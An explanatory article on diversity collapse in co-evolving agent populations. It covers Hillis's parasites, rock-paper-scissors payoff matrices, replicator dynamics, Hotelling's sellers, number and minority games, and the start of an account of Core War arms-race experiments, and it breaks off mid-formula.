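# Diversity Collapse in Co-evolving Populations

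## What are co-evolving populations, and what counts as a loss of diversity?

A co-evolving population is one or more sets of agents in which each agent's success depends on other agents that are also changing. The agents may be short computer programs, neural networks that play a game, or language models that write questions for one another. Researchers build such populations because competition between agents can provide a test that gets harder as they improve, which a designer often cannot. The risk is that the agents get better at beating one another but end up behaving alike. Diversity collapse is a lasting fall in the variety of behaviour, either within a population or between separately run populations.

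### From evolution to co-evolution

Much of this vocabulary comes from evolutionary computation, which copies a few processes from biology. The computer starts with many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one and discards the low scorers (selection). The survivors pass their make-up on to a new generation (inheritance), often with the first part of one parent spliced to the last part of another. Mutation adds small random changes. Over thousands of rounds, the candidates tend to get better. Reinforcement learning replaces the random changes with computed adjustments to a network's weights, but which behaviour becomes more common still depends on a score. An agent's genotype is what it is made of, such as code, weights or a prompt. Its phenotype is how it behaves or performs, and two agents with quite different code can have the same phenotype.

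*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reported the early success that made co-evolution attractive. Hillis wanted to evolve short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put a list in order whatever its contents. For lists of 16 items, the best hand-designed networks had shrunk from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis first evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each network on a random sample of test lists. Typically one solution, or a few equally good ones, appeared early, and their variants spread until they made up most of the population. The runs then tended to get stuck, and the best network had 65 steps.

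Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, a "parasite", was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at the same spot on a grid failed to sort. With parasites, the best network had 61 steps, one more than the record at the time. Hillis attributed the gain partly to variety: when a large group of networks shares a flaw, tests that expose the flaw multiply and the group shrinks. He also credited more efficient testing, since the easy lists that nearly every network could sort died out. He published no measurement of diversity, so his result doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety. Still, in the field's founding success, competition broke up a uniform population, which is the reverse of diversity collapse.

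### Scores that depend on the company

Once the tests evolve, the same score can mean different things at different times. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on co-evolutionary dynamics, separates absolute fitness, which is measured against a fixed standard, from relative fitness, which is measured against current rivals. A score against a panel of opponents picked in advance is not relative in this sense, because the panel never adapts. Relative fitness is convenient because it lets us judge tennis players by counting victories, without defining what makes a good player. Popovici, Bucci and colleagues (2012), in *Coevolutionary Principles*, accordingly present co-evolution as a method for problems where no scoring function is available.

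Scores from different generations can't be compared directly because the opponents change too. A player who wins 60% of matches in both generation 10 and generation 100 may have improved enormously, stayed the same, or got worse along with everyone else. Even the ranking of two agents can flip as the opposing population changes, a problem that *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) treats as central to co-evolutionary learning. For example, paper ranks above scissors when most opponents play rock, but below it when most play paper.

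Set-ups differ in who plays whom. In a one-population set-up, the agents play each other, so an agent's opponents are also its rivals for a place in the next generation. In a two-population set-up, such as Hillis's, hosts (networks) face parasites (tests) but compete for survival only with other hosts. In self-play, an agent trains against itself, its past versions or close relatives; *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it by interaction with copies or past versions. In the simplest form, the computer trains a new version to beat the current one, replaces the current one with it, and repeats. Some systems also keep an archive, a store of past or varied agents that can serve as opponents, parents or results. Language-model self-play often has a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. This resembles hosts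 and parasites, except that a single model may fill both roles.

### The payoff matrix

A payoff matrix records how a set of agents fare against each other. The entry in row *i*, column *j* is agent *i*'s average result against agent *j*. For rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, it looks like this:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
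| **rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so each entry reappears across the diagonal with its sign reversed.

A contest is transitive if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. It is intransitive if cycles occur, as they do here. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a stricter definition, under which a game is transitive if each agent *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) and its result against *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). No ratings can produce the table above, because rock's would have to exceed scissors', scissors' would have to exceed paper's, and paper's would have to exceed rock's. They prove that every game of the general kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they note that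 few games are purely one or the other. This matters because self-play relies on the assumption that a version able to beat the latest version can also beat all the earlier ones, which fails in a cyclic game.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock. It is also the best response to someone who throws rock and paper half the time each. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, paper averages +½ against that player, scissors averages 0 and rock averages −½. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random mixtures, from which no player gains by changing alone. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players throw each option a third of the time, so every reply averages zero.

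Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy or a population's mixture. It is 1 for a player who always throws rock, ½ for the rock-and-paper player and 0 for the even mixture. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for research on learning in games, defines it for a pair of players as the average amount each could gain by switching to a best response. This definition gives the same numbers when both players use the same strategy in this game.

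All these quantities depend on which strategies are in the table. Without scissors, paper never loses, so it is the equilibrium of the remaining two-by-two matrix and its exploitability is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that observers have only partly seen. Once a population has no scissors players, its games provide no evidence that paper can be beaten.

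### Four events that go by the name of collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several different events. The agents within one population may become alike, independent runs may reach the same behaviour, or the descendants of one ancestor may take over a population. A single agent's outputs may also become less varied, as when a language model answers a prompt with nearly the same text every time.

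A toy case shows that none of these requires any of the others. Two separate runs each have three agents that play many rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A "rock-leaner" throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper-leaners and scissors-leaners favor their own moves in the same proportions. At the start, run A has one agent of each kind, run B has two rock-leaners and a paper-leaner, and every agent descends from a different founder.

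| Event | Run A afterwards | Run B afterwards | Founders behind run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in one run become alike | three scissors-leaners | as before | three |
| Separate runs become alike | as before | one leaner of each kind | three |
| One ancestor's descendants take over | one leaner of each kind | as before | one |
| One agent's outputs narrow | one always-rock player, one paper-leaner, one scissors-leaner | as before | three |

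Some of these changes increase another kind of diversity. Run B becomes more varied within itself when it comes to match run A, and the agent that switches to playing only rock differs more from its neighbours than before.

Variety of descent and variety of behaviour can also differ in working systems. Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, sketch one population with five distinct behaviours whose members are on average two steps apart on the family tree, and another with two behaviours whose members are on average six steps apart. They ran five selection methods on five problems. In their main experiment, with 500 individuals over 500,000 generations, the two kinds of variety showed no consistent correlation, and under some methods the correlation was negative. The individuals faced fixed scoring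 rules, so the result applies to co-evolution only by analogy. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017) reports something similar for a simulated community whose members do co-evolve. At intermediate diversity, the correlation between closeness of descent and similarity of traits was near zero, because the traits kept changing while the family tree did not. A positive correlation appeared only once the community had filled up and the traits had settled.

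Independent runs can also become more alike without the population inside any one run becoming uniform. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) found that the behaviour of competing programs, but not their code, converged weakly across independent runs, while an archive preserved variety within each round of the search.

In the strict sense, diversity collapse means that agents within a population become alike or that separate runs become alike. One ancestor's descendants taking over, or one agent's outputs narrowing, may contribute to collapse, but each is a different observation that needs its own evidence. The distinction is less clear when a single model plays every role in self-play, because the only variety left is in its outputs and in any past versions the system has kept. In all these cases, the number of agents is not a reliable measure of diversity. Balduzzi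 and colleagues give the example of adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors. The payoff matrix grows from three rows to four, but the range of behaviour stays the same because the extra agent is a clone, meaning a copy or near-copy of one already present.

### Cycling, disengagement and mediocre stable states

The word "collapse" is also used more loosely. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* lists "training collapse" among the results of unreliable scores, and *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) warns of the collapse of one side in an arms race. Neither phrase refers to a loss of diversity, and co-evolution can fail in several ways without one.

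Cycling is a population's return to strategies it had already abandoned. A self-play agent that begins with rock learns paper in order to beat itself, then scissors, then rock again. Each new strategy beats the last, but the agent makes no overall progress. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) say that such a population "chases its own tail". Cartlidge attributes the problem to relative fitness, because agents are rewarded only for beating their contemporaries and can lose skills that worked against earlier opponents. A cycling population may look uniform at any one moment, so a single snapshot cannot establish a lasting loss of diversity. It may also stay varied throughout. Cartlidge recounts a field study of side-blotched lizards in which three types of male, each able to invade one of the others when rare, rose and fell in frequency over six years.

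Disengagement occurs when one side beats all its opponents. Everyone on a side then scores the same, so the scores provide no selection signal. If twenty beginners each play a grandmaster, all twenty lose, and the results can't be used to choose among them, however much they differ. Cartlidge explains how this happens in a host-and-parasite system. Only parasites that a few hosts can still beat are useful for distinguishing good hosts from bad, but because they sometimes lose, these parasites score worst and leave few offspring. Eventually none remain, and both populations drift. Agents that learn by gradient, meaning by small computed adjustments, have a similar problem. In the Elo model used for chess ratings, the chance of winning levels off near certainty when the rating gap is large, so, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, training against a much weaker opponent yields almost no learning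 signal.

A mediocre stable state is a balance between co-evolving strategies that persists although much better strategies exist. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who deliberately lose every game they play as Black. Each player wins half the time, as in honest play between equals, and their chess stays bad. His other example is a varied population that guesses coin tosses, split into agents that always say heads and agents that always say tails. Against a fair coin, both groups are right half the time, as often as an agent that guesses at random, so their scores don't reveal a weakness. But a coin that always lands tails would defeat every agent that always says heads on every toss.

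## When does competition make agents alike, and when does it keep them different?

Competing agents become alike when a successful strategy spreads faster than the others can recover. They tend to stay different when a strategy's advantage shrinks as more agents adopt it. Several mechanisms make agents more alike, and some do so even when no agent copies another.

### Takeover by a better strategy

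The replicator equation is the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory. It assumes a very large population in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. It also describes some forms of learning. *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair, 2024) notes that it is the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, an algorithm that repeatedly raises the probability of actions with high payoffs.

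Suppose a strategy has share *x* and earns *s* more than the only alternative, whatever the mix. The average payoff then lies *s*(1 − *x*) below the strategy's own, so its share changes at the rate

*x*′ = *s* *x*(1 − *x*).

Growth is slow at the start, when there are few copies, and slow at the end, when there are few rivals left to replace. The natural logarithm of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), rises by *s* per unit of time. Going from 1% to 99% raises the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the takeover lasts about 9.2/*s* time units. With an advantage of 0.1 it takes about 92 units, and with an advantage of 0.01 about 919.

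During a takeover, variety rises and then falls. If *x* is the new strategy's share of the population, the chance that two randomly drawn agents use different strategies is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which starts at 2%, reaches 50% when half the agents use the new strategy, and then returns to 2%.

Strictly transitive contests give one agent a constant advantage over another, even though each agent's score depends on its opponents. In these contests, each result is the difference between two agents' ratings, so an agent's average result is its own rating minus the population's mean rating. The difference between two agents' average results therefore equals the difference between their ratings, whoever else is playing. Without new mutants, the top-rated strategy takes over.

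The same happens in any zero-sum contest with only two strategies and one population. In a population of rock and paper players where paper has share *x*, paper averages 1 − *x* and rock averages −*x*. Paper's advantage is always 1, however common it is. Selection can therefore preserve more than one strategy in a symmetric zero-sum contest only if there are at least three strategies or a tie.

### Loss by chance

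Variety also disappears when no strategy has any advantage. Suppose each of the *N* agents in a new generation copies a randomly chosen agent from the old one. Two new agents have a 1-in-*N* chance of copying the same parent, which makes them alike. Otherwise, they differ as often as their two parents do. The expected chance that two agents differ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each generation. After 25 generations, about 28% (0.95²⁵) of the original variety is left for *N* = 20, compared with nearly 99% for *N* = 2,000.

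When two competing populations disengage, everyone on a side scores the same, so selection can't favour any of them. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) describes a test bed for studying this, based on Watson and Pollack's "greater than" game, in which the larger of two numbers wins. Each agent is a string of 100 bits, and its number is the count of ones. There are two populations of 25, and mutation can be biased to make improvement easier for one side. In an example from *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest* (2022), mutation favoured ones in the parasites and zeros in the hosts. Both sides climbed to about 50 by generation 150, but later disengaged and drifted. Random copying among 25 agents removes, on average, 4% of the variety per generation. With equal biases, the two sides stayed engaged and came close to 100.

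Mutation restores some of the lost diversity. If each copy has a small probability *μ* of being an entirely new strategy, the chance that two agents differ settles near 2*Nμ*/(1 + 2*Nμ*). With a mutation rate of 1%, that is about 29% for 20 agents and 98% for 2,000. Convergence in a small population is therefore poor evidence that competition caused it, unless the experimenters also run a control in which scores have no effect.

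Comparing separate runs helps distinguish chance from selection. Suppose many runs start with the same 20 equally common strategies and no mutation. If one strategy has a clear advantage and the populations are large, nearly every run ends with that strategy. If chance alone determines the outcome, every run still ends with a single strategy, but each of the 20 is equally likely to survive, so two runs end with the same one only one time in 20.

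### The same opponents, the same answer

Agents that never copy each other can still converge if they train against the same mix of opponents. Suppose the opponents in rock-paper-scissors are 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Paper averages +0.3 against them, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. A hundred separate learners with different starting points would all do best by learning paper. If they then play each other, they all switch to scissors, and the population cycles while staying uniform.

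Competition stops pushing agents towards a single strategy when several strategies tie for best. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy averages zero against an opponent that plays the three throws equally often, so learners facing that opponent can remain different. Learners that improve in small steps may also settle on different strategies, because each stops at the best one it can reach.

Training agents against different opponents does more to keep them different in some games than in others. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a transitive game reduces to a single dimension of skill, so every opponent rewards the same kind of improvement. In a nontransitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, different opponents can reward different kinds of improvement. A learner that meets mostly rock learns paper, while one that meets mostly paper learns scissors.

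### Sellers on a line

In 1929, the economist Harold Hotelling published a model that shows how competitors can become alike when each makes the best choice for itself. In its simplest version, customers live evenly spaced along a street of length 1 and buy from the nearest seller at a fixed price. Each seller picks a location to win as many customers as possible.

With two sellers, the one on the left serves everyone to its left and half of the customers between the two. Each seller gains customers by moving towards the other, so they meet in the centre with half the market each. A seller that then moved away by a distance *d* would lose *d*/2 of the market. Customers walk an average of 1/4 of the street. If the sellers stood at 1/4 and 3/4 instead, each would still serve half the market and the average walk would be only 1/8, but either seller could take customers from the other by moving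 inwards. Competition for relative success therefore pulls the sellers together, even though customers walk further on average.

No set of fixed positions is stable for three sellers. A seller alone at either end of the group gains by moving inwards, so in a stable arrangement the leftmost and rightmost sellers would each have to share a spot. With only three sellers, all of them would then be on the same spot with a third of the market each, and any one of them could take nearly half or more by moving slightly to one side.

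Four sellers settle in pairs at 1/4 and 3/4, where each serves a quarter of the market and none can gain by moving alone. A seller that moves outwards loses customers. One that moves anywhere into the gap between the pairs serves half of that gap, which is still a quarter of the market. One that joins the other pair gets a third of half the market, or a sixth.

The model supports two distinct behaviours with four competitors, but only one with two. It contains no inheritance, no chance and no seller of higher quality. Adding a competitor can end uniform behaviour, though it doesn't necessarily produce as many kinds of behaviour as there are competitors.

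### Skills that no rival tests

Watson and Pollack's number games reduce co-evolution to comparing numbers, so an observer can check whether agents that win more have really improved. *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a set of lecture slides by Noble, summarises the results for two populations of 25 agents evolving integers between 0 and 100. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each agent met 15 opponents, but they periodically disengaged when each met only one.

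In a harder version, each agent has ten numbers, and the number on which two agents differ most decides their contest. The populations specialised in a few numbers at a time, which researchers call focusing or over-specialisation, and never produced good all-rounders. If an agent differs from its rivals mainly in its third number, a mutation that raises that number and slightly lowers the seventh helps it win more contests. The lower seventh number doesn't affect the results until the agent meets an opponent that differs from it more in that number than in the third.

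*Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (de Jong and Pollack, 2003) describes an experiment in which learners tended to get worse at skills that weren't tested. Each learner had five numbers, one for each skill, and faced an evolving set of tests that also had five numbers each. A learner passed a test if its number in the same position as the test's highest number was at least as high. If every test had its highest number in the same position, the tests measured only one skill. Each mutation changed two of a learner's numbers by amounts between −0.15 and +0.05, so an untested number lost 0.05 on average whenever a mutation changed it. Of the mutations that raised one number, 86% lowered another, typically by more.

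De Jong and Pollack judged progress by each learner's lowest number, averaged over 100 runs. Most methods neglected at least one number, and performance even got worse. Sustained progress came only from methods that replaced a test only with its own offspring, and only if the offspring distinguished every pair of learners that its parent did and at least one more. That rule preserved tests of different skills. All the methods made some progress in the easiest game, where every test checked both of the learner's numbers and mutation had no downward bias.

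Focusing leads to diversity collapse when all the agents face the same narrow tests and so neglect the same skills. In principle, they could instead specialise in different skills and stay diverse. Number games are still used as a benchmark. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024), for example, uses a version with three numbers per agent.

A third game by Watson and Pollack compares two agents on the number where they are most similar, and the higher value wins. This rule creates cycles. Funes and Pujals's *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution* gives the example of (0, 0), (−1, 2) and (2, 1). Here (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) on the first number, (−1, 2) beats (2, 1) on the second, and (2, 1) beats (0, 0), also on the second. Noble reports that this rule could lower true quality by more than random drift would explain.

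Cycles don't always stop progress. Funes and Pujals study a simple hill-climber that keeps one agent, mutates it and accepts the mutant if it wins. They prove that in the two-number game it improves at a constant average speed, because winning mutations increase the numbers on average. It drifts with no overall direction only if the winning mutations average to zero. This result may differ from Noble's account because of the number of dimensions or the use of populations.

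In their analysis, stronger selection also narrows the search. When the hill-climber produces many mutants at once and keeps the winner of a tournament among them, its steps concentrate on a single direction as the number of mutants grows, leaving other winning directions unexplored. Separate runs would then move the same way. The full proofs cover a restricted family of two-dimensional games, so this is an example of how strong selection can align runs, not a general law.

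### How likeness produces hierarchy

Cyclic contests can keep several strategies alive, but the cycles may disappear as agents converge. In *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, Cebra and Strang (2022) describe each agent by a list of traits and assume that the expected result of a contest depends smoothly on both players' traits. When the agents' traits are similar enough, this function is nearly linear. Swapping the players must also reverse the sign of the result, and any linear function with this property is the difference between the two players' ratings. Contests among similar agents are therefore almost transitive.

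More exactly, for agents close to a reference point *z*, the result of *x* against *y* is approximately

*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) + (*x* − *z*)ᵀ*H*(*y* − *z*),

where *r* is a local rating and *H* is a table of numbers describing how one player's traits interact with the other's. Only the last term can produce cycles. It multiplies two small differences, while the rating term contains single ones. If the population's spread halves, the rating term roughly halves and the cyclic term falls to about a quarter.

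A small invented game shows the change. When an agent with traits (*a*, *b*) plays one with traits (*c*, *d*), the result is (*a* − *c*) + (*ad* − *bc*). Agent A has traits (0, *k*), B has (−*k*, −*k*) and C has (*k*, −*k*), so *k* sets how different they are. A positive entry in the table means the agent named first wins.

| Spread *k* | A against B | B against C | C against A | Cyclic share of the contest |
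|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +4 | +6 | 97% |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.5 | +0.75 | 24% |
| 0.1 | +0.11 | −0.18 | +0.11 | 1% |

The rules are the same at all three spreads. At the widest, the results form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At the two smaller spreads, C beats both of the others and A beats B, so the ranking is C, A, B. The last column uses Cebra and Strang's measure, which splits the results into a part that ratings explain and a part that runs evenly around the loop, then compares the squares of the two parts.

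This completes a feedback loop in which convergence, whatever its cause, makes the surviving agents easier to rank. The best of them then have a steady advantage and take over, which causes further convergence. Cebra and Strang simulated evolution in standard and randomly generated games. In almost all cases, the traits converged and the contests approached perfect transitivity, even when the initial population was almost perfectly cyclic.

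The argument rests on conditions that some contests break:

- Results must change smoothly with traits. Hotelling's sellers violate this, because a seller's share can jump as it passes a rival. The rougher the function, the more alike agents must be before a ranking appears.
- The agents must already be similar, or something must make them so. Cebra and Strang prove that similarity leads to transitivity, and leave the conditions under which populations concentrate to other work.
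- The local rating must have a slope. Near a peak, where small changes of trait hardly affect the rating, the straight-line term vanishes and cycles may persist however similar the agents become.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens when there is no overall direction of improvement, even among players who are close to playing each move equally often. Suppose each player throws its favourite move in a fraction *λ* of rounds and chooses evenly among the three moves in the rest. The paper-lover then beats the rock-lover by an average of *λ*² per round, and the rock-lover beats the scissors-lover, and the scissors-lover beats the paper-lover, by the same amount. Reducing *λ* towards zero shrinks these margins but preserves the cycle.

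Hierarchy could also come from skill rather than similarity. Cebra and Strang cite evidence that Go is highly cyclic among a deliberately diverse set of agents but transitive among agents that DeepMind trained. They also mention the "spinning top" account, in which cycles are common among mediocre players and rare among excellent ones. Trained agents are usually more alike and more skilled than random ones, so a ranking among them isn't enough to tell whether similarity or skill removed the cycles.

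### When being rare pays

In rock-paper-scissors with all three throws present, success undermines itself. Paper does well while rock is common, its growth feeds scissors, and the growth of scissors lets rock recover. Write *r*, *p* and *q* for the shares of rock, paper and scissors. The average payoff in a zero-sum contest is zero, so the replicator equation becomes

*r*′ = *r*(*q* − *p*), *p*′ = *p*(*r* − *q*), *q*′ = *q*(*p* − *r*).

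The three growth rates in brackets add up to zero. Their sum is the rate at which the logarithm of the product *rpq* changes, so the product stays constant. If a population starts at 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the product is 0.03. The shares circle around the even mixture, and none ever drops below about 17.7%, because the product would then be less than 0.03.

This protection is weaker than it looks, because nothing pulls the population back to the even mixture. A population that starts near the edge, where at least one type is rare, keeps returning there. From starting shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, shares fall as low as about 0.33%. A type can recover fully from that share in the equation, but in a population of 100 it amounts to less than one agent, so the type could die out.

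Chance also reduces diversity in any finite population. Three agents in a new generation have three different parents with probability (1 − 1/*N*)(1 − 2/*N*), and random copying multiplies the expected value of *rpq* by this factor each generation. With 100 agents, the expected product falls by about 3% per generation, to about 5% of its original value after 100 generations. Gradual selection in this game leaves the product unchanged, so by this measure the cycle protects against chance no better than no competition at all.

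Once one throw has died out, one of the other two soon takes over. Without scissors, paper has a constant advantage of 1 over rock and grows from 1% to 99% in about 9.2 time units. Updating the whole population in large jumps also pushes it toward losing a throw, even without chance. Each jump multiplies the three shares by factors that average 1, and the product of three positive numbers that average 1 is at most 1. The product of the shares, *rpq*, therefore shrinks unless the population is at the even mixture.

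A small change in the score reverses the tendency. Let a win earn *w* while a loss still costs 1. The logarithm of *rpq* then changes at the rate

(*w* − 1)[1 − 3(*rp* + *pq* + *qr*)].

The expression in square brackets is zero at the even mixture and positive everywhere else. Who beats whom doesn't determine which way the population moves. It spirals in towards the even mixture if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, and out towards the edge if a loss subtracts more.

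*Intransitivity and coexistence in four species cyclic games* (Lütz, Risau-Gusman and Arenzon, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion for four competing species. It found that all four persist only if the contest has a minimum amount of intransitivity. The outcome also depends on how fast each species invades the others, so knowing which species beats which was not enough to predict it.

### Minority games

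Minority games directly reward agents for being different. An odd number of agents each choose side 0 or side 1, and those on the less crowded side win. A simple continuous version replaces the constant *s* in the takeover equation with *s*(1 − 2*x*), where *x* is the share choosing side 1. Side 1 then has an advantage when *x* is below one half and a disadvantage when *x* is above it, so both choices survive and the population returns to an even split after a disturbance.

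In the usual version, each agent holds a few lookup tables, or strategies, that turn the last *m* winning sides into a choice for the next round. It uses the table that would have won most often so far. All agents see the same history, so two agents with the same tables and the same starting preferences always switch tables at the same time.

*Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems* (Wong, Lim and Gao, 2018) shows how agents can end up making the same choice even when they are rewarded for being different. When agents started with no preference among their strategy tables, many moved to the same side at once, overshot and then moved back. With short memories and nearly identical preferences, these swings grew in proportion to the population size. If each agent had chosen by an independent coin toss, the swings would have grown only with the square root of the population size.

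Wong and colleagues then gave the agents random initial preferences. Agents that shared a table became less likely to use it at the same time, and the swings shrank. Over a wide range, doubling their measure of initial diversity halved the variance. The initial differences in preference lasted because each round changed a table's score by the same amount for every agent, so a gap between two agents never closed. The benefit disappeared when memories were long relative to the number of agents. The agents did not evolve, so the result concerns coordination within a fixed population.

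Giving each agent more strategies did not help either. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, 1,001 players with memories of five rounds generally did worse as the number of strategies each had rose from two to nine. They switched strategies more often, and players who switched often tended to lose.

In *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, Li, Riolo and Savit let memory length evolve. Agents started with memories of 1 to 16 rounds. After every 20,000 rounds, half of the poorest agents received new random strategies, sometimes with a different memory length. The researchers ran about 140 experiments with 101 to 801 agents. In the end, most agents had short memories, and these agents were also the richest. In one run with 401 agents, both the number of agents at each memory length and their wealth dropped sharply at about seven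 rounds.

This happened even though agents had to act differently from most others to succeed. Nor did agents copy winners, since only poor performers were removed and their replacements were random. Rewarding varied choices therefore doesn't preserve variety in every other trait. The agents kept splitting between the two sides while their range of memory lengths narrowed. Agents within that range could still use different lookup tables, since there are 4 possible tables for a memory of one round, 16 for two and 256 for three.

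### Near-uniform populations that become varied again

When two populations compete, as Hillis's networks and tests did, a strategy may benefit from being rare only after a delay, because the other population needs time to adapt. Rabani and colleagues ask whether populations that adapt to each other in this way stay diverse. Their model has two sexually reproducing species with zero-sum payoffs between them. It assumes very large populations and weak selection, so reproduction mixes genes much faster than selection changes their frequencies.

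In a single species with fixed payoffs, under mild conditions, almost every starting population ends as a genetic monoculture. Competition with another evolving species can prevent this, and earlier work showed that when each species has only two phenotypes, the two species together always keep some variety.

Rabani and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail with only three phenotypes. In their example, each species has two genes with two variants each, giving the genotypes 00, 01, 10 and 11. The mixed genotypes, 01 and 10, behave identically and so count as one phenotype. Species A earns 1 when both species play 00 or both play 11, and loses 1 when one plays 00 and the other plays 11. Species B gets the opposite. A mixed genotype loses half a point against 00 or 11 and ties with another mixed genotype.

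Species A would benefit from being half 00 and half 11, because B couldn't then adapt to it, but sexual reproduction prevents this. When genes recombine freely and both variants of each gene are equally common, all four genotypes occur in equal numbers, so half the population has the inferior mixed genotypes, 01 and 10. Selection against these pushes A towards either 00 or 11, and B then adapts and pushes A towards the other.

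The mathematics closely parallels rock-paper-scissors. Each of the four genes has two variants, and the key quantity is the product of all eight variants' shares. In rock-paper-scissors the corresponding product stays constant. Here, when the two genes within each species have the same frequencies, it falls continually unless the population is exactly balanced. The populations spiral outwards, and both species repeatedly come arbitrarily close to being uniform at the same time. Rabani and colleagues extend this result to all starting points except a set of measure zero, which a randomly chosen start would almost surely miss.

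Their main theorem limits the loss of variety in games with no pure Nash equilibrium, a state in which each gene settles on one variant and no single gene could do better for its species by changing. In these games, variety keeps coming back and spends an unlimited total time above some positive level. A species that has become uniform in the wrong type is poorly adapted to its rival, so the few remaining carriers of other variants multiply. If the game has a strict pure equilibrium, where any single change leaves the species worse off, a substantial set of starting populations converges to it and variety does not return in this way.

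The recovery depends on some carriers of the rare variants surviving. In the equations, no variant's share ever reaches zero, but a finite population without mutation can permanently lose a variant during a single period of near-uniformity. In Rabani and colleagues' simulation, these periods lengthened roughly geometrically, so at a random moment late in the run, both species would probably be nearly uniform.

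### What tips a contest one way or the other

For two strategies, the direction depends on how the advantage changes with the share. Let E(A, B) be what A earns against B, and so on for the other pairs. When A has share *x*, its advantage over B is

*x*[E(A, A) − E(B, A)] + (1 − *x*)[E(A, B) − E(B, B)].

The second bracket determines whether a rare A can invade a population of B, and the first determines whether a population of A can resist a rare B. Both strategies survive if each does better against the other than the other does against itself. If each does worse, the more common one spreads, as when drivers choose a side of the road. Which side a population ends up on then depends on chance at the start.

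Competition can therefore affect a single population and a collection of separate runs in opposite ways. The table assumes that populations are large and start with every strategy present, though not always in the same proportions.

| How a strategy's advantage behaves | Within one population | Across separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | one strategy takes over | the same strategy wins each time |
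| Grows as the strategy spreads | one strategy takes over | different runs may settle on different ones |
| Shrinks and reverses as it spreads | a stable mixture | similar mixtures |
| Zero-sum cycle of three | shares keep rotating | runs are at different points of the rotation |

Changing which agents are present, or who plays whom, can move a contest from one row of the table to another. In rock-paper-scissors, removing scissors ends the cycle and lets paper take over. With a narrower set of tests, agents may compete on one skill instead of many. Adding a fourth seller to Hotelling's street allows sellers to settle at two locations instead of one.

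Smaller populations need a stronger reward for rarity to keep both choices in use. In a minority game with an advantage of *s*(1 − 2*x*) and random copying among *N* agents, selection near the even split removes a fraction *s*/2 of any deviation per generation, while chance adds a variance of 1/(4*N*). The two effects balance when the share's typical deviation is 1/(2√(*Ns*)). With *s* = 0.1 and 1,000 agents, that is 5 percentage points, and both choices persist for a very long time. With 20 agents, the formula gives 35 points, so one of the choices is likely to disappear before long, even though rarity is still an advantage.

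## What have experiments with competing programs and language-model agents found?

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Kumar and colleagues used it to test how an arms race changes programs. They ran 96 arms races, each starting from a different program. Over the rounds, the programs got better at beating opponents they had never faced, and their results against those opponents became more similar across runs, but their source code stayed as varied as before. It is less clear whether competition caused the convergence, and other groups' experiments provide part of the answer.

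### How the arms race works

In Core War, players write programs, called warriors, in an assembly-like language named Redcode. The simulator places the warriors at random positions in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors then take turns executing instructions. Code and data share memory, so a warrior can overwrite its rivals or itself. Each warrior starts with one process (a running thread) and can start more. A process dies if it executes the instruction DAT, and a warrior loses when its last process dies. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory as bombs. Others copy themselves to many places, or scan for an enemy before attacking.

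The algorithm is called Digital Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. A run starts with a human-written warrior, *w*₀. In the first round, the algorithm evolves a new warrior, *w*₁, to do as well as possible in battle with *w*₀. In the second, it evolves *w*₂ for a battle with both *w*₀ and *w*₁, and so on. Each round's champion remains an opponent, unchanged, in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues also tried shorter histories, in which the new warrior faces only the last few champions, or only the latest one.

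This is self-play against past versions rather than a population whose members all adapt at once, so a loss of diversity can appear between separate runs or between the successive champions of one run.

The score is relative. In a battle of *N* warriors that lasts *T* steps, the warriors still alive at each step share *N*/*T* points equally. Warrior *i*'s fitness is its total,

Fitness(*i*) = Σ (*N*/*T*) × *A*ᵢ / (number of warriors alive),

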